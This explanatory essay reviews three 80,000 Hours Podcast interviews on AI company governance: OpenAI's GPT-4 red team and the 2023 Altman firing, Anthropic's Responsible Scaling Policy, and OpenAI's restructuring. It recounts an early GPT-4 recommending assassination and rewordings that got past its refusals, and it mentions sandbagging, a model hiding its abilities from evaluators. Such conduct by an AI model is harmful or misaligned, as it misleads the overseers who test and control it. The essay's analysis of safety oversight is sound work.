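# The 80,000 Hours Podcast on how AI companies govern themselves: Nathan Labenz, Nick Joseph and Rose Chan Loui

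## The podcast, the three guests and the evidence each could offer

The 80,000 Hours Podcast is a long-form interview show about the world's most pressing problems and how listeners can use their careers to work on them. Its publisher, also called 80,000 Hours, is a London nonprofit that researches which careers do the most good and gives career advice, according to LittleSis, a database of ties between influential people and organisations. The name refers to the rough length of a working life. The nonprofit grew out of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to try to find the best ways of helping others. The podcast started in June 2017. Rob Wiblin, the nonprofit's head of research at the end of 2023, hosts most episodes, and Keiran Harris is the producer.

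Between December 2023 and November 2024, Wiblin published three interviews that bear on what, if anything, can make an AI company stop or change course when its technology becomes dangerous. Nathan Labenz had tested OpenAI's GPT-4 model before its public release. Nick Joseph ran model training at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals. Rose Chan Loui is a specialist in nonprofit law at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA).

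| Episode | Guest | Recorded | Published | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 176 | Nathan Labenz | 27 November 2023 | 22 December 2023 | over 2 h 50 min |
| 197 | Nick Joseph | 30 May 2024 | 22 August 2024 | about 2 h 30 min |
| 209 | Rose Chan Loui | November 2024 | 27 November 2024 | about 1 h 20 min |

Wiblin booked Labenz in a hurry, ten days after OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman was already back in the job, and the board still had not explained the dismissal. Labenz had so much to say that Wiblin split the conversation in two, and 80,000 Hours released the second half separately.

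About an hour of episode 176 comes from Labenz's own show, The Cognitive Revolution, where he told his OpenAI story to his co-host, Erik Torenberg, more or less as a monologue. The recording was made on 21 November 2023, four days after the dismissal, according to notes on the page for another episode of that show, *From Poetry to Programming*. Wiblin asked his questions afterwards, and they were mostly about what to make of the story rather than whether Labenz had it right.

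Wiblin and Harris (2024) published the Joseph interview, *Nick Joseph on whether Anthropic's AI safety policy is up to the task*, twelve weeks after it was recorded. The Chan Loui episode came out quickly because officials in two states were still looking into the plan she was analysing.

### What could restrain an AI company

A frontier AI company trains the most capable general-purpose models of its day. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it, and Anthropic makes Claude. In 2024, Wiblin counted these two companies and Google DeepMind as the biggest three. OpenAI's stated goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do most economically valuable work better than people.

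In January 2023, Altman described the worst case for AI as "lights out for all of us". Chief executives rarely talk about their products this way, even when the products are dangerous. If he is even possibly right, it matters a good deal who could overrule the company.

One candidate is the board of directors, which can dismiss the chief executive. In most companies the directors answer to shareholders, so a board has little reason to block a product that is profitable and legal. OpenAI's directors sat on the board of a charity and owed their duty to its purpose. In June 2023 Altman offered the board's power over him as a reason to trust the company: "The board can fire me and I think that's important." The board fired him five months later. This power is only useful, though, if the directors know what the company is building and the staff and investors will put up with a dismissal.

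A company can also write a safety policy for itself. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published in 2023, ties the company's precautions to the dangerous capabilities its models show in tests. OpenAI followed that December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind released its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, about a week before Wiblin interviewed Joseph. Such policies are attractive because the people who write them understand the technology. The worry is that the company writes the rules, runs the tests and interprets the results, and can change the rules when they become inconvenient.

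Outside law does not depend on the company's goodwill. When Labenz spoke there was not much of it aimed at AI. An American executive order of 30 October 2023 obliged developers to tell the government when they trained a model with more than about 10²⁶ computing operations, which Labenz, a self-described lifelong libertarian, found a very light burden. He guessed that perhaps ten companies would reach the threshold in the next year or two. (President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.)

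Charity law is much older. American states require a charity to use its assets for its stated purpose, and a state's attorney general, its chief law officer, can go to court to enforce this. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and keeps most of its assets in California, so it answers to the attorneys general of both states. Charity law applies to OpenAI only because OpenAI began as a charity, which makes it a slightly accidental kind of AI regulation, and it does not address whether a model is safe.

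OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit research organisation. In 2019, short of donations, it created a for-profit business that could take investors' money but capped their returns and remained under the nonprofit's control. In 2024 it announced a plan to end that control and turn the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns.

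Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic as a public benefit corporation, and it has never had a parent charity. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects some of Anthropic's directors, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company.

### What each guest could know

Labenz studied chemistry at Harvard. His company, Waymark, uses generative AI to turn text into video advertisements. He was its chief executive until 2022, when he switched to leading its AI research. Waymark was a minor customer of OpenAI, but it got early access to the model that became GPT-4 because OpenAI was still small that year (Labenz puts its revenue at $25 million to $30 million) and Waymark was known there for giving useful feedback.

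He was startled by what it could do and asked to join the red team, the people OpenAI had asked to look for dangerous or unwanted behaviour before release. In the 80,000 Hours transcript, he says he dropped all his other work. The programme lasted about two months, and for a while he wrote half the messages in the group's channel.

This gave him good first-hand knowledge of a few fairly narrow matters: how an early GPT-4 behaved in the second half of 2022, how the OpenAI staff who ran the programme answered his questions, and what one board member said to him. He could not see the rest of OpenAI's safety work, and he later concluded that there had been much more of it than he had feared. He had no inside information about Altman's dismissal a year later, only a theory that he made clear was speculation.

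Labenz had reasons both to criticise OpenAI and to stay on good terms with it. OpenAI ended his part in the red team early, which might leave anyone with a grudge. But Waymark kept using OpenAI's models, OpenAI featured Waymark on its website, and Labenz said he did not want to hurt the relationship. He waited about a year before telling the story. A customer takes some risk by criticising such an important supplier, which makes his criticisms more believable. His frequent praise for OpenAI should probably be treated with more caution. He also kept everyone in the story anonymous, which was considerate but makes his account hard to check.

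Joseph was Anthropic's head of training and managed more than 40 people. He told Wiblin that, strictly speaking, he was in charge of pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next word of text from the internet, and which in many cases takes about 99% of the computing power. If test results ever required a halt under Anthropic's safety policy, his team would have to stop its work. He could therefore describe what it is like to work under the policy and whether colleagues take it seriously.

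Joseph was less well placed to explain the policy in detail. In the 80,000 Hours transcript, he begins by saying that the policy is "not my direct role" and that the colleagues who designed it know it better. Wiblin asked why a model had to succeed half the time at certain self-replication tasks before Anthropic would worry, and Joseph could not recall the exact thresholds. When they discussed how much more capable a model might become between rounds of tests, he said that the size of the jumps between Anthropic's models was confidential.

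Wiblin introduces Joseph as one of Anthropic's original cofounders. Joseph describes his start more modestly, saying he had spent about eight months on OpenAI's safety team when its leaders left, most of them to start Anthropic, and he "went to join" them. Either way, he arrived when the company had no code, and took over the pre-training team when it had five people. As an early and senior employee speaking in public about his employer's best-known safety commitment, he can't be expected to be its harshest critic, which makes the weaknesses he does admit more credible.

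Chan Loui had never worked at either company, as far as the interview reveals. She earned her law degree at New York University, practised for decades with a focus on nonprofits and tax disputes, and became the founding executive director of UCLA's Lowell Milken Center for Philanthropy and Nonprofits. Earlier in 2024 she and two UCLA colleagues had written a paper on OpenAI's board, in which they concluded that protecting the charity's interests against profit motives would probably be "a heroic task". She therefore came to the interview having already formed a view as a nonprofit lawyer, and she gave no sign of having money at stake.

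Chan Loui relied mostly on documents: OpenAI's certificate of incorporation in Delaware, its registration with the California attorney general, the statements on its website and the nonprofit's financial filings. She could say quite precisely from these what OpenAI had promised, and to whom. She had much less evidence about the negotiations themselves, and she says so repeatedly in the 80,000 Hours transcript. She could not see the for-profit's tax returns, did not know every subsidiary through which newer investors had come in, and deferred to investment bankers on what the nonprofit's claim was worth.

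Some of what Chan Loui passed on was hearsay, for instance that $37 billion was the low estimate for compensating the nonprofit, or that the nonprofit's lawyers agreed it should get something extra for giving up control. She may well have had good sources, but she did not name them. Wiblin evidently found her useful, as she came back for 80,000 Hours' *Emergency pod* in February 2025, when Elon Musk, an early donor to OpenAI, bid $97.4 billion for control of it.

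### The host's own connections

Wiblin had connections to two of the four OpenAI directors who voted to dismiss Altman. He had interviewed Helen Toner in 2019, and Tasha McCauley sat on the board of Effective Ventures Foundation, the fiscal sponsor of 80,000 Hours, which gave it a legal home and handled its money. Wiblin was therefore discussing whether OpenAI's board had acted sensibly while one of its members helped to oversee his own organisation's parent charity.

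He disclosed both connections on air, almost two hours and fifty minutes into the episode, and said they had not given him "the inside track". That was late, given how much of the episode is about that board.

There is little sign that the connection biased Wiblin toward the directors who fired Altman. He said he was baffled that they would not explain themselves. He thought OpenAI did not stand out as less safe than its competitors, and he went out of his way to praise Altman for not using competition with China as an excuse to rush. He interviewed Toner again on 25 September 2025, this time partly about her role on the board, according to ivy.fm's *Podcast appearances and mentions of rob wiblin*.

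The tie to Joseph is more personal. When asked how he ended up at Anthropic, Joseph said that 80,000 Hours had contacted him while he was at Vicarious, an AI company that had turned to robotics, and urged him to start working on safety immediately. He had also had a short coaching session with 80,000 Hours advisers, probably at an effective altruism conference, and he credited the organisation with useful introductions. Wiblin said he had not realised it had influenced Joseph so much.

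A good part of the same episode is, in effect, a recruitment talk. Wiblin asked Joseph for his pitch for working at Anthropic, and Joseph listed openings, including some on the team that maintains the RSP. 80,000 Hours advises people on careers, so it has a stake in whether Anthropic is a good place to send them. Wiblin also put the opposing case. He relayed the view of Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, that people should not take jobs that make frontier models more capable, and he told Joseph that his was such a job. Labenz liked the interview enough to re-run it for his own listeners, as *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, with Nick Joseph, from the 80,000 Hours Podcast*.

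Wiblin also has his own view of the stakes. When Chan Loui asked him how risky he thought AGI was, he put the chance that humanity goes extinct "one way or another" at more than 10%, though he thought it more likely that things would go extremely well. His questions reflect his concern about the risk. In his introduction to the Joseph interview, he lists five objections to company safety policies, all of them worries that the policies will turn out too weak.

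## Nathan Labenz's testimony on OpenAI and the firing of Sam Altman

### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. It said only that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors, which had made their job harder, as Fortune (2023) reported. Four of the six directors made the decision: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founder, and the three directors who did not work at the company, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, who resigned in protest. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

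Murati began working for Altman's return almost immediately, and by the end of the weekend the directors had replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. They had also discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever said in an October 2025 deposition that Anthropic had raised practical obstacles and that the talks ended very quickly.

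On Monday the staff threatened in a letter to resign and follow Altman to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed it, including Sutskever, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Chinese by 凤凰网科技 in *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026). By 22 November Altman had his job back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, also joined. Taylor and Summers oversaw a review of the affair and chose the law firm WilmerHale to carry it out, OpenAI (2023) announced.

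When Labenz recorded his monologue, he still thought the whole company might move to Microsoft.

### Two months with an early GPT-4

Labenz's doubts about OpenAI began before he joined the red team. In a routine customer interview, an OpenAI employee asked him whether the new model might be useful in office work, when Labenz already preferred it to going to the doctor. The employee replied, reasonably, that OpenAI had built many models and never quite knew which one would break through.

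Labenz says in the 80,000 Hours transcript that the red team was "not that good of an effort". It was small, and most of its members did little. Many did not know how to get good results from a language model, which took some skill in 2022. One tester reported no improvement over GPT-3, and Labenz was sure the tester was using the model badly. OpenAI's staff gave little guidance. They also told the testers not to run benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, so Labenz worked through benchmark questions by hand.

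OpenAI had trained this early version with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people score a model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. At that stage answers scored well only for satisfying the user, so the model would help with any request, however vile. When Labenz posed as an anti-AI extremist, it eventually recommended assassination and named possible targets. He concluded that making a model powerful and making it refuse to do harm are separate engineering tasks, and that a company can complete the first with little progress on the second.

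Labenz judged this model too weak to cause a catastrophe, so he did not think it was too dangerous to release, but the next one worried him. He asked what conditions a model had to meet before launch and whether OpenAI had a plan for keeping control of later models. The staff politely told him that they had a plan but could not share it.

The next version was labelled "Safety" and came with a note that it should refuse every unsafe category of request. It refused when Labenz asked outright, but the simplest rewordings got past it within minutes. When he reported this, an OpenAI employee replied that he could not reproduce the problem. I think this would be the most worrying detail in the story if the employee spoke for the company, because although weak safeguards are to be expected in an early version, someone at OpenAI seems to have thought these worked.

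Labenz told the staff he would have to go above them. He consulted a few well-connected friends. They had not known how capable the model was, and nearly all advised speaking privately to a board member. The director he met had seen a demonstration and heard that the model was good, but had never used it. Labenz remembers the director saying, "I'm confident I could get access to it if I wanted to." He urged the director to try the model and find out whether OpenAI's control measures were keeping up with its capabilities.

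Soon afterwards the red team's organizers called to tell Labenz he was out, because he had been talking to others about the model. Another tester had reported him, apparently fearing that news of such a powerful system would speed up the race to build more of them. The director told Labenz that he had been guilty of "indiscretions" and promised to pursue the matter internally, without him.

Labenz says he remembers the meeting with the director vividly, but has recalled it so often that the memory may be slightly corrupted, so the exact words he reports deserve less weight than the general picture. OpenAI had an ordinary reason to be annoyed, since he had described an unreleased product to outsiders. Even so, a director learned about the company's most important model from a customer, and then seems to have relied on the company's staff to judge whether that customer was trustworthy.

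### Why he changed his mind

OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 with GPT-3.5, a weaker model, although GPT-4 had already finished training. Labenz spent the first day trying his old red-team prompts on it. Users soon found ways round its safeguards, but this took some ingenuity, and the safeguards were far better than any he had seen as a tester. He concluded that OpenAI was deliberately trying out the safeguards on the less capable model. He wrote to congratulate the team, and later told them that OpenAI would radicalise some testers if it showed them alarming things and then told them nothing. The team said they would do some things differently next time.

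More good news followed in 2023. Researchers at Microsoft published careful studies of what GPT-4 could do. OpenAI joined its rivals in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices, and promised the White House that outsiders would test its models before release. In July it announced the Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. It pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

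By August, Labenz told Wiblin that it was hard to imagine "a much better game board" for the arrival of human-level AI. He said the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all took the danger seriously, and he could easily picture leaders who did not. He had also come to accept OpenAI's case for releasing models early. In his view, chips and data were accumulating whether or not anyone released a model, and the algorithms were simple enough that somebody would eventually find a good one. He thought it was better for the public to encounter weaker systems first than to be surprised by a much stronger one.

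Labenz reported during the red-teaming that GPT-4 would help with a certain kind of fraud, and it still did so after launch. He tested it again after each update and sent OpenAI the same email, and OpenAI thanked him for the feedback each time. The version released in November 2023 refused the most blatant form of the request but still complied with a subtler one.

Labenz's larger objection was to OpenAI's goal of building AGI. The company had recently made "AGI focus" its first core value and declared that anything that did not serve it was out of scope. Labenz thought capabilities were improving much faster than the means of controlling them, and he called this single-mindedness "ideological". GPT-4 seemed to him very useful and not yet very dangerous, and he wanted to stay at that level for a while. He thought companies could make plenty of money from specialised systems, each superhuman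 at one job and poor at others. Wiblin liked this as a way to gain a few years but doubted it could last, since someone would build the general system anyway.

Holding both views is a little odd, because if OpenAI was rushing towards something it could not control, the game board was perhaps not so good. Labenz answered that the company's safety effort was serious and "certainly not negligent", though that did not make it adequate. His position is coherent, but it depends on how serious the effort really was. He had tested ChatGPT's safeguards himself, but much of his other evidence consisted of announcements.

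### What became of the Superalignment pledge

The 20% pledge was the most concrete of those announcements, and Labenz praised it for bringing some accountability. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never received what OpenAI had promised. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told him that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, even though its total use never came close to 20%. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1–2%, according to a summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*.

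The pledge was ambiguous from the start. Twenty per cent of the computing power secured by July 2023, spread over four years, is much less than 20% of everything a fast-growing company would own by 2027, and many people took the pledge to mean the larger amount. According to the accounts given to Kahn, though, the team received far less than the promised share.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) quoted him that August when it reported more departures, including that of the cofounder John Schulman. Goldman (2024) reported that OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team less than a year after announcing it and moved its work into wider research.

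OpenAI continued to work on safety. Board member Zico Kolter testified in 2026 that about 200 people there worked on it across several teams, according to TechYes. But a headcount doesn't show whether those teams get the computing power they need. Outsiders learned about the shortage from Leike's public complaints when he resigned and from the people who talked to Kahn. Labenz could not have known about it in 2023. His own tests of ChatGPT still support his revised opinion of OpenAI, but one of his better reasons for it no longer holds.

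### His guesses about the firing

Labenz doubted that his own complaint had led the board to fire Altman, and thought it had at most "planted a seed". He had seen one director who did not grasp how important GPT-4 was. He inferred that Altman had failed to make this clear, but the director may just have been incurious.

Labenz theorised that two or three directors had probably distrusted Altman for some time, though they could point to no single flagrant offence. In his account, Sutskever then came to agree with them, which turned an even split on the six-person board into a four-to-two majority, and they acted in a hurry in case Sutskever changed his mind. Labenz thought a recent research advance had probably alarmed Sutskever, since staff had reportedly written to the board about one.

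When Wiblin published the interview a month later, he added that almost everyone involved had denied that the conflict was about a specific disagreement over safety or strategy, which fit poorly with parts of Labenz's account. He still thought the directors might have doubted whether Altman approached the work with enough seriousness or integrity.

The explanation that the board slowly lost trust in Altman has held up very well. According to OpenAI's summary of the WilmerHale review, the firm examined more than 30,000 documents and attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust between Altman and the board. Toner gave much the same explanation in her testimony in Musk v. OpenAI, a suit that a jury rejected in May 2026, as Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. She said there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's honesty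 and his resistance to oversight, Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*. McCauley told the court that the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them, according to the Piedmont Exedra.

Toner's testimony also supported Labenz's impression that directors did not hear about important things. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, the Daily Journal reported. Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, said the board had voiced "extreme concern" about it, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. Zilis was hardly a neutral witness, since she works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children. The launch had first reassured Labenz about OpenAI, but some directors saw it as an example of what was wrong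 there.

Labenz was right that Sutskever mattered, but wrong to think he turned against Altman late. Reuters reported in *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) that Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. Sutskever said in his deposition that he had been waiting until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly to Altman, which happened after a series of departures. At the outside directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He did not send it to Altman because he feared Altman would make the discussions disappear.

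The reasons that Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave under oath concern Altman's conduct, and nothing here points to a research advance. That part of the theory now seems to have come from that week's rumours.

It is less clear whether the firing was about safety. WilmerHale found that it did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024). Toner told The TED AI Show in May 2024 that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. That month she and McCauley also argued in The Economist that companies like OpenAI could not be relied on to govern themselves when under pressure to make a profit. Taylor and Summers rejected Toner and McCauley's account in the same magazine, citing WilmerHale's findings and saying they had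 found Altman forthcoming.

Taylor and Summers had overseen that review, and OpenAI published only a summary of it, so their reply is not independent confirmation. Murati's later evidence also suggests that trust and safety were hard to separate. She testified that Altman had falsely told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*. The directors could have thought a chief executive they could not believe was dangerous even if they had no objection to any particular product, which is close to what Wiblin suggested in 2023.

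The case against Altman also has weaknesses. Sutskever got most of the screenshots in his memo from Murati. He did not check her stories with the other people involved, and said it hadn't occurred to him to do so. He also called the board's process rushed and its members inexperienced. Altman told the court that he considered himself honest and trustworthy.

### The off button and the staff

The week's outcome may matter more than its causes. Wiblin read Labenz a passage by Ezra Klein, a New York Times columnist, who argued that OpenAI's nonprofit board was supposed to be able to push the off button, but that "there is no off button". Klein said the business could re-form elsewhere, and that Google, Meta, Anthropic and others were building similar models anyway. He concluded that keeping AI in humanity's service was a job for governments. Wiblin broadly agreed, saying that no body inside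 a company could cause much delay as long as the staff wanted to carry on and the government did not stop them.

Wiblin himself replied that the directors never told the staff that anything needed switching off. They told the staff almost nothing. Meanwhile, McCauley testified, she and her colleagues heard reports that Altman and Brockman were telephoning employees about an "evil coup". Sutskever said he had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way. A board that made its case with evidence might have done better, so November 2023 was a poor test of what a well-prepared board could do.

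I think a weaker version of Klein's argument still holds. The board could have let everyone leave. Sutskever recalled that when executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner answered that this could be consistent with its mission. But the staff would then have continued their work at Microsoft, where the charity had no authority. Labenz guessed that this prospect had changed Sutskever's mind, and Sutskever later said he had backtracked to save the company from destruction.

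Labenz told people at OpenAI, "You are now the last check." The staff knew what they were building, could easily find other work, and had just shown that they could overrule the board. He thought 5% of them, about 35 people, would be enough if they said publicly that something was wrong and were ready to quit over it. For this to work, employees would need to know what their company was doing, so he was uneasy about Anthropic, which he understood to share its most sensitive techniques only with those who needed them. This secrecy protects against spies but leaves fewer employees able to object.

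The staff had money at stake. OpenAI was arranging for employees to sell some of their shares at a valuation Labenz put at $90 billion, and he doubted that Microsoft would have matched it. That doesn't prove that they signed for the money. Many presumably liked Altman, or were angry with a board that would not explain itself, and Murati has said that the company would probably have fallen apart without him. But in November 2023 loyalty, anger and money all gave them reason to sign. An employee who wants to stop a profitable model would have to act against at least one of these motives and persuade colleagues to do the same.

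The events of 2024 are not encouraging on this point. Leike and others who thought safety was losing out mostly resigned, singly or in small groups. Rosie Campbell, who worked on preparing for AGI, left after OpenAI told her at the end of the year that it was closing her team. Their departures attracted attention, and Leike's public criticism was the sort of thing Labenz had hoped for. But people who resign lose their access to inside information and their say in any later staff revolt, and the colleagues who stay are likely to have fewer doubts.

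## Nick Joseph's account of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

### The policy in May 2024

Anthropic tried to settle in advance, through its Responsible Scaling Policy, what would justify stopping, a question OpenAI's board had left open in November 2023. The first version of the policy, from September 2023, was still in force when Wiblin interviewed Joseph in May 2024.

Anthropic modeled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level is a tier of risk with its own precautions. In the 80,000 Hours transcript, Wiblin and Joseph put Claude 3, then Anthropic's newest model, at ASL-2, meaning it was impressive but could not cause a catastrophe. At that level, Anthropic trained the model to refuse harmful requests and guarded its weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, against opportunistic thieves.

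Anthropic named red-line capabilities for the next tier, ASL-3. No model should have these until stronger precautions were in place. One was enabling a non-expert to make a weapon of mass destruction as easily as an expert could. Others concerned large cyberattacks and the first steps towards a model acting on its own.

A test for the red line would come too late, because any model that passed it would already be dangerous. So Anthropic used easier tests, called yellow-line evaluations. In biology, its testers tested Claude 3 with multiple-choice questions and compared how well people did relevant tasks using Claude and using a search engine. The autonomy tasks included planting a flaw in popular open-source software and writing a worm that could spread to undefended machines. The testers used a version of the model that had not been trained to refuse, because anyone who stole the weights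 could remove that training.

If a model crossed a yellow line, Anthropic could go to its board, argue that the test was bad and write a better one. Otherwise it had to bring in the ASL-3 precautions. The company's security had to keep out criminals and other non-state hackers, though probably not governments. Experts also had to try their hardest to get dangerous help from the model, and Anthropic could not release it until its safeguards held. If the company could not secure such a model, it had to stop training. It had also promised to define ASL-4 before it trained any ASL-3 model.

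### The safety buffer

Yellow-line tests are useful only if a model passes them well before it becomes dangerous. Anthropic measured this margin in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power. It had to run the tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute, and it aimed to set the yellow lines a factor of six below the red ones.

Suppose a model trained with 100 units of effective compute falls just short of the yellow line. The red line should then be at about 600 units. The next compulsory test comes at 400, well past the yellow line, so in the worst case the sixfold buffer leaves a margin of only 1.5 times (600 ÷ 400) before the red line. If the testers have underestimated the model and the red line is really at 350, Anthropic will have trained a dangerous model before it runs the next test.

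Wiblin raised Zvi Mowshowitz's objection that the gap between four and six was too small, because a sudden jump in ability or poor testing could carry a model past the red line. Anthropic would then have to decide whether to delete a model it had spent a fortune on. Joseph said the size of the buffer was a judgement call that seemed reasonable to him. He said the improvement from Claude 2 to Claude 3 had been bigger than the gap, but that nobody really knew how much effective compute separated the yellow lines from the red ones.

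Mowshowitz's objection looks stronger given Anthropic's review of the policy's first year. In its public log of the policy's versions, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that its tests in one domain had not been explicitly designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Its techniques could not predict buffers with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It judged the risk minimal because abilities were still improving fairly smoothly. That may well have been true, but the margin of 1.5 came from a number Anthropic did not know how to measure.

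### Why Joseph liked a conditional rule

Joseph mainly argued that people who disagree about whether AI will become dangerous can still agree on what to do if it does. A sceptic who thinks no model will ever help with a bioweapon loses nothing by accepting precautions for a model that can. OpenAI and Google had adopted similar policies, which suggests the idea appealed to other companies, though Joseph admitted that some sceptics still saw no point in discussing it.

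He also thought the policy put safety teams under the same pressure as product teams. Once a model reached ASL-3, Anthropic could not make money from releasing it until the safeguards worked. Roughly every week, someone on a safety team asked him when a model would reach that level, because their deadline depended on its capabilities rather than a set date. About 8% of the staff worked on security. The pressure on safety teams could also make models less safe, because a team holding up the company's main product has a strong reason to decide that its safeguards are good enough.

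Joseph did not rule out a pause in AI development. He thought that if Anthropic asked for one in 2024, only the most careful companies would take part, and the careless ones would pull ahead. He wanted to wait until a company could publish tests showing that a model had a catastrophic ability, along with the company's failed attempts to make it safe, because he thought this evidence would convince more people.

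This assumes that the evidence will be clear when it arrives, but so far it has been getting less clear. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like.

### The objections and Joseph's answers

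Wiblin complained that the policy was full of vague terms. For instance, it required that non-state attackers be "unlikely" to steal the model weights, and that states be unable to do so without "significant expense". Joseph agreed that much depended on people interpreting the policy in good faith. He hoped to make it more concrete over time, but thought a very precise rule that turned out to be wrong would damage the policy's credibility.

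One remedy is to put a number on the risk, as aviation engineers do. Wiblin had read a critic who wanted companies to estimate, for example, the yearly probability that someone would steal the weights, and compare it with a stated limit. The critic, whom Wiblin did not name, was probably Siméon Campos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. His *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023) makes a similar argument. Joseph replied that people would mistake security experts' hunches for calculations. Yet he also said that staff should use such estimates internally. If the estimates are good enough to guide Anthropic's decisions, it is hard to see why governments should get only the word "unlikely", which Wiblin worried officials would hear as "no chance".

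Wiblin also wanted outsiders to apply the policy, the way accountants audit a company's books. Joseph said he would feel more comfortable with that, but he thought it impractical in 2024 because AI had no established profession of auditors whom everyone trusted to certify, for example, that a model could not copy itself across the internet.

When Wiblin asked on Twitter for people's biggest reservations, the most common answer was that nothing legally stopped Anthropic from dropping the policy when it mattered. Joseph replied that he would refuse if someone told him to train a model in breach of the policy, and that his team would refuse if he tried anyway. His answer is a fairly good reason to think Anthropic would not secretly break its rules. It is less reassuring about the risk that Anthropic would change them, since the board had a procedure for doing so.

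Wiblin then pointed out that OpenAI had also cited its unusual board as a safeguard, and that the board had lost as soon as it tried to use its power. Joseph answered that the Long-Term Benefit Trust really could elect Anthropic directors, and would in time elect a majority of them. But OpenAI's directors also had real legal authority. Joseph seemed to recognise this, because he added that everything ultimately depended on a culture in which the staff cared about the risks. He wanted both good rules and good people, so that each could make up for failures in the other.

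The policy also had an escape clause for a race with reckless competitors. Wiblin suspected that it could nullify the whole policy, because some competitor would probably be less careful. Joseph described it as a last resort for some high-stakes contest near the arrival of AGI, and said Anthropic would not use it merely because it was falling behind commercially.

Wiblin's hardest question was about security. At higher levels Anthropic expected to need protection against the best state hackers, which nobody knew how to provide. Wiblin predicted that the company would eventually have to choose between a very long pause and a weaker policy, and would face strong pressure to weaken the policy. "People don't need to follow incentives," Joseph said. He said Anthropic should pause, put all its effort into safety and security, and if that failed, tell governments and other companies how serious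 the danger was. He expected governments to act once the danger was tangible.

Joseph worried most about elicitation, or getting a model to show what it can do. Testers can show that a model can do something, but if it fails, a better researcher might have got it to succeed. The October 2024 review supported this concern, as some of Anthropic's tests had left out basic techniques such as letting the model reason step by step. A model might also hide its abilities on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Joseph hoped that weaker models would try this first and get caught. He also worried about risks that nobody had thought to test for.

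### What became of the duty to pause

Joseph said people should lose trust in Anthropic if it publicly changed the policy in a way that everyone thought was silly and that really added risk. Anthropic has since revised the policy eight times.

| Version | In force from | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Regular tests every six months instead of three; more flexibility |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes; separate thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research |
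| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Full rewrite, without the duty to pause; adds safety roadmaps and risk reports |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clarifies that Anthropic may still pause if it sees fit |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Trust can request outside reviews of risk reports and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
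| 3.4 | July 2026 | Keeps the approach of 3.0 |

Anthropic's original policy, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fall behind. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026, and Firstpost reported that it blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

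The latest version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), argues that the danger to society depends on every developer. If one company stops while the others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company loses its chance to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic now lists what it will do by itself separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It promises to follow the more demanding list only where it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same.

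For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that the industry protect the models' weights even against top-tier states, while its own plan is to fund and complete ambitious research projects on how this might be possible. That is more honest than promising something nobody can deliver, but it is also very close to the weakening Wiblin had predicted.

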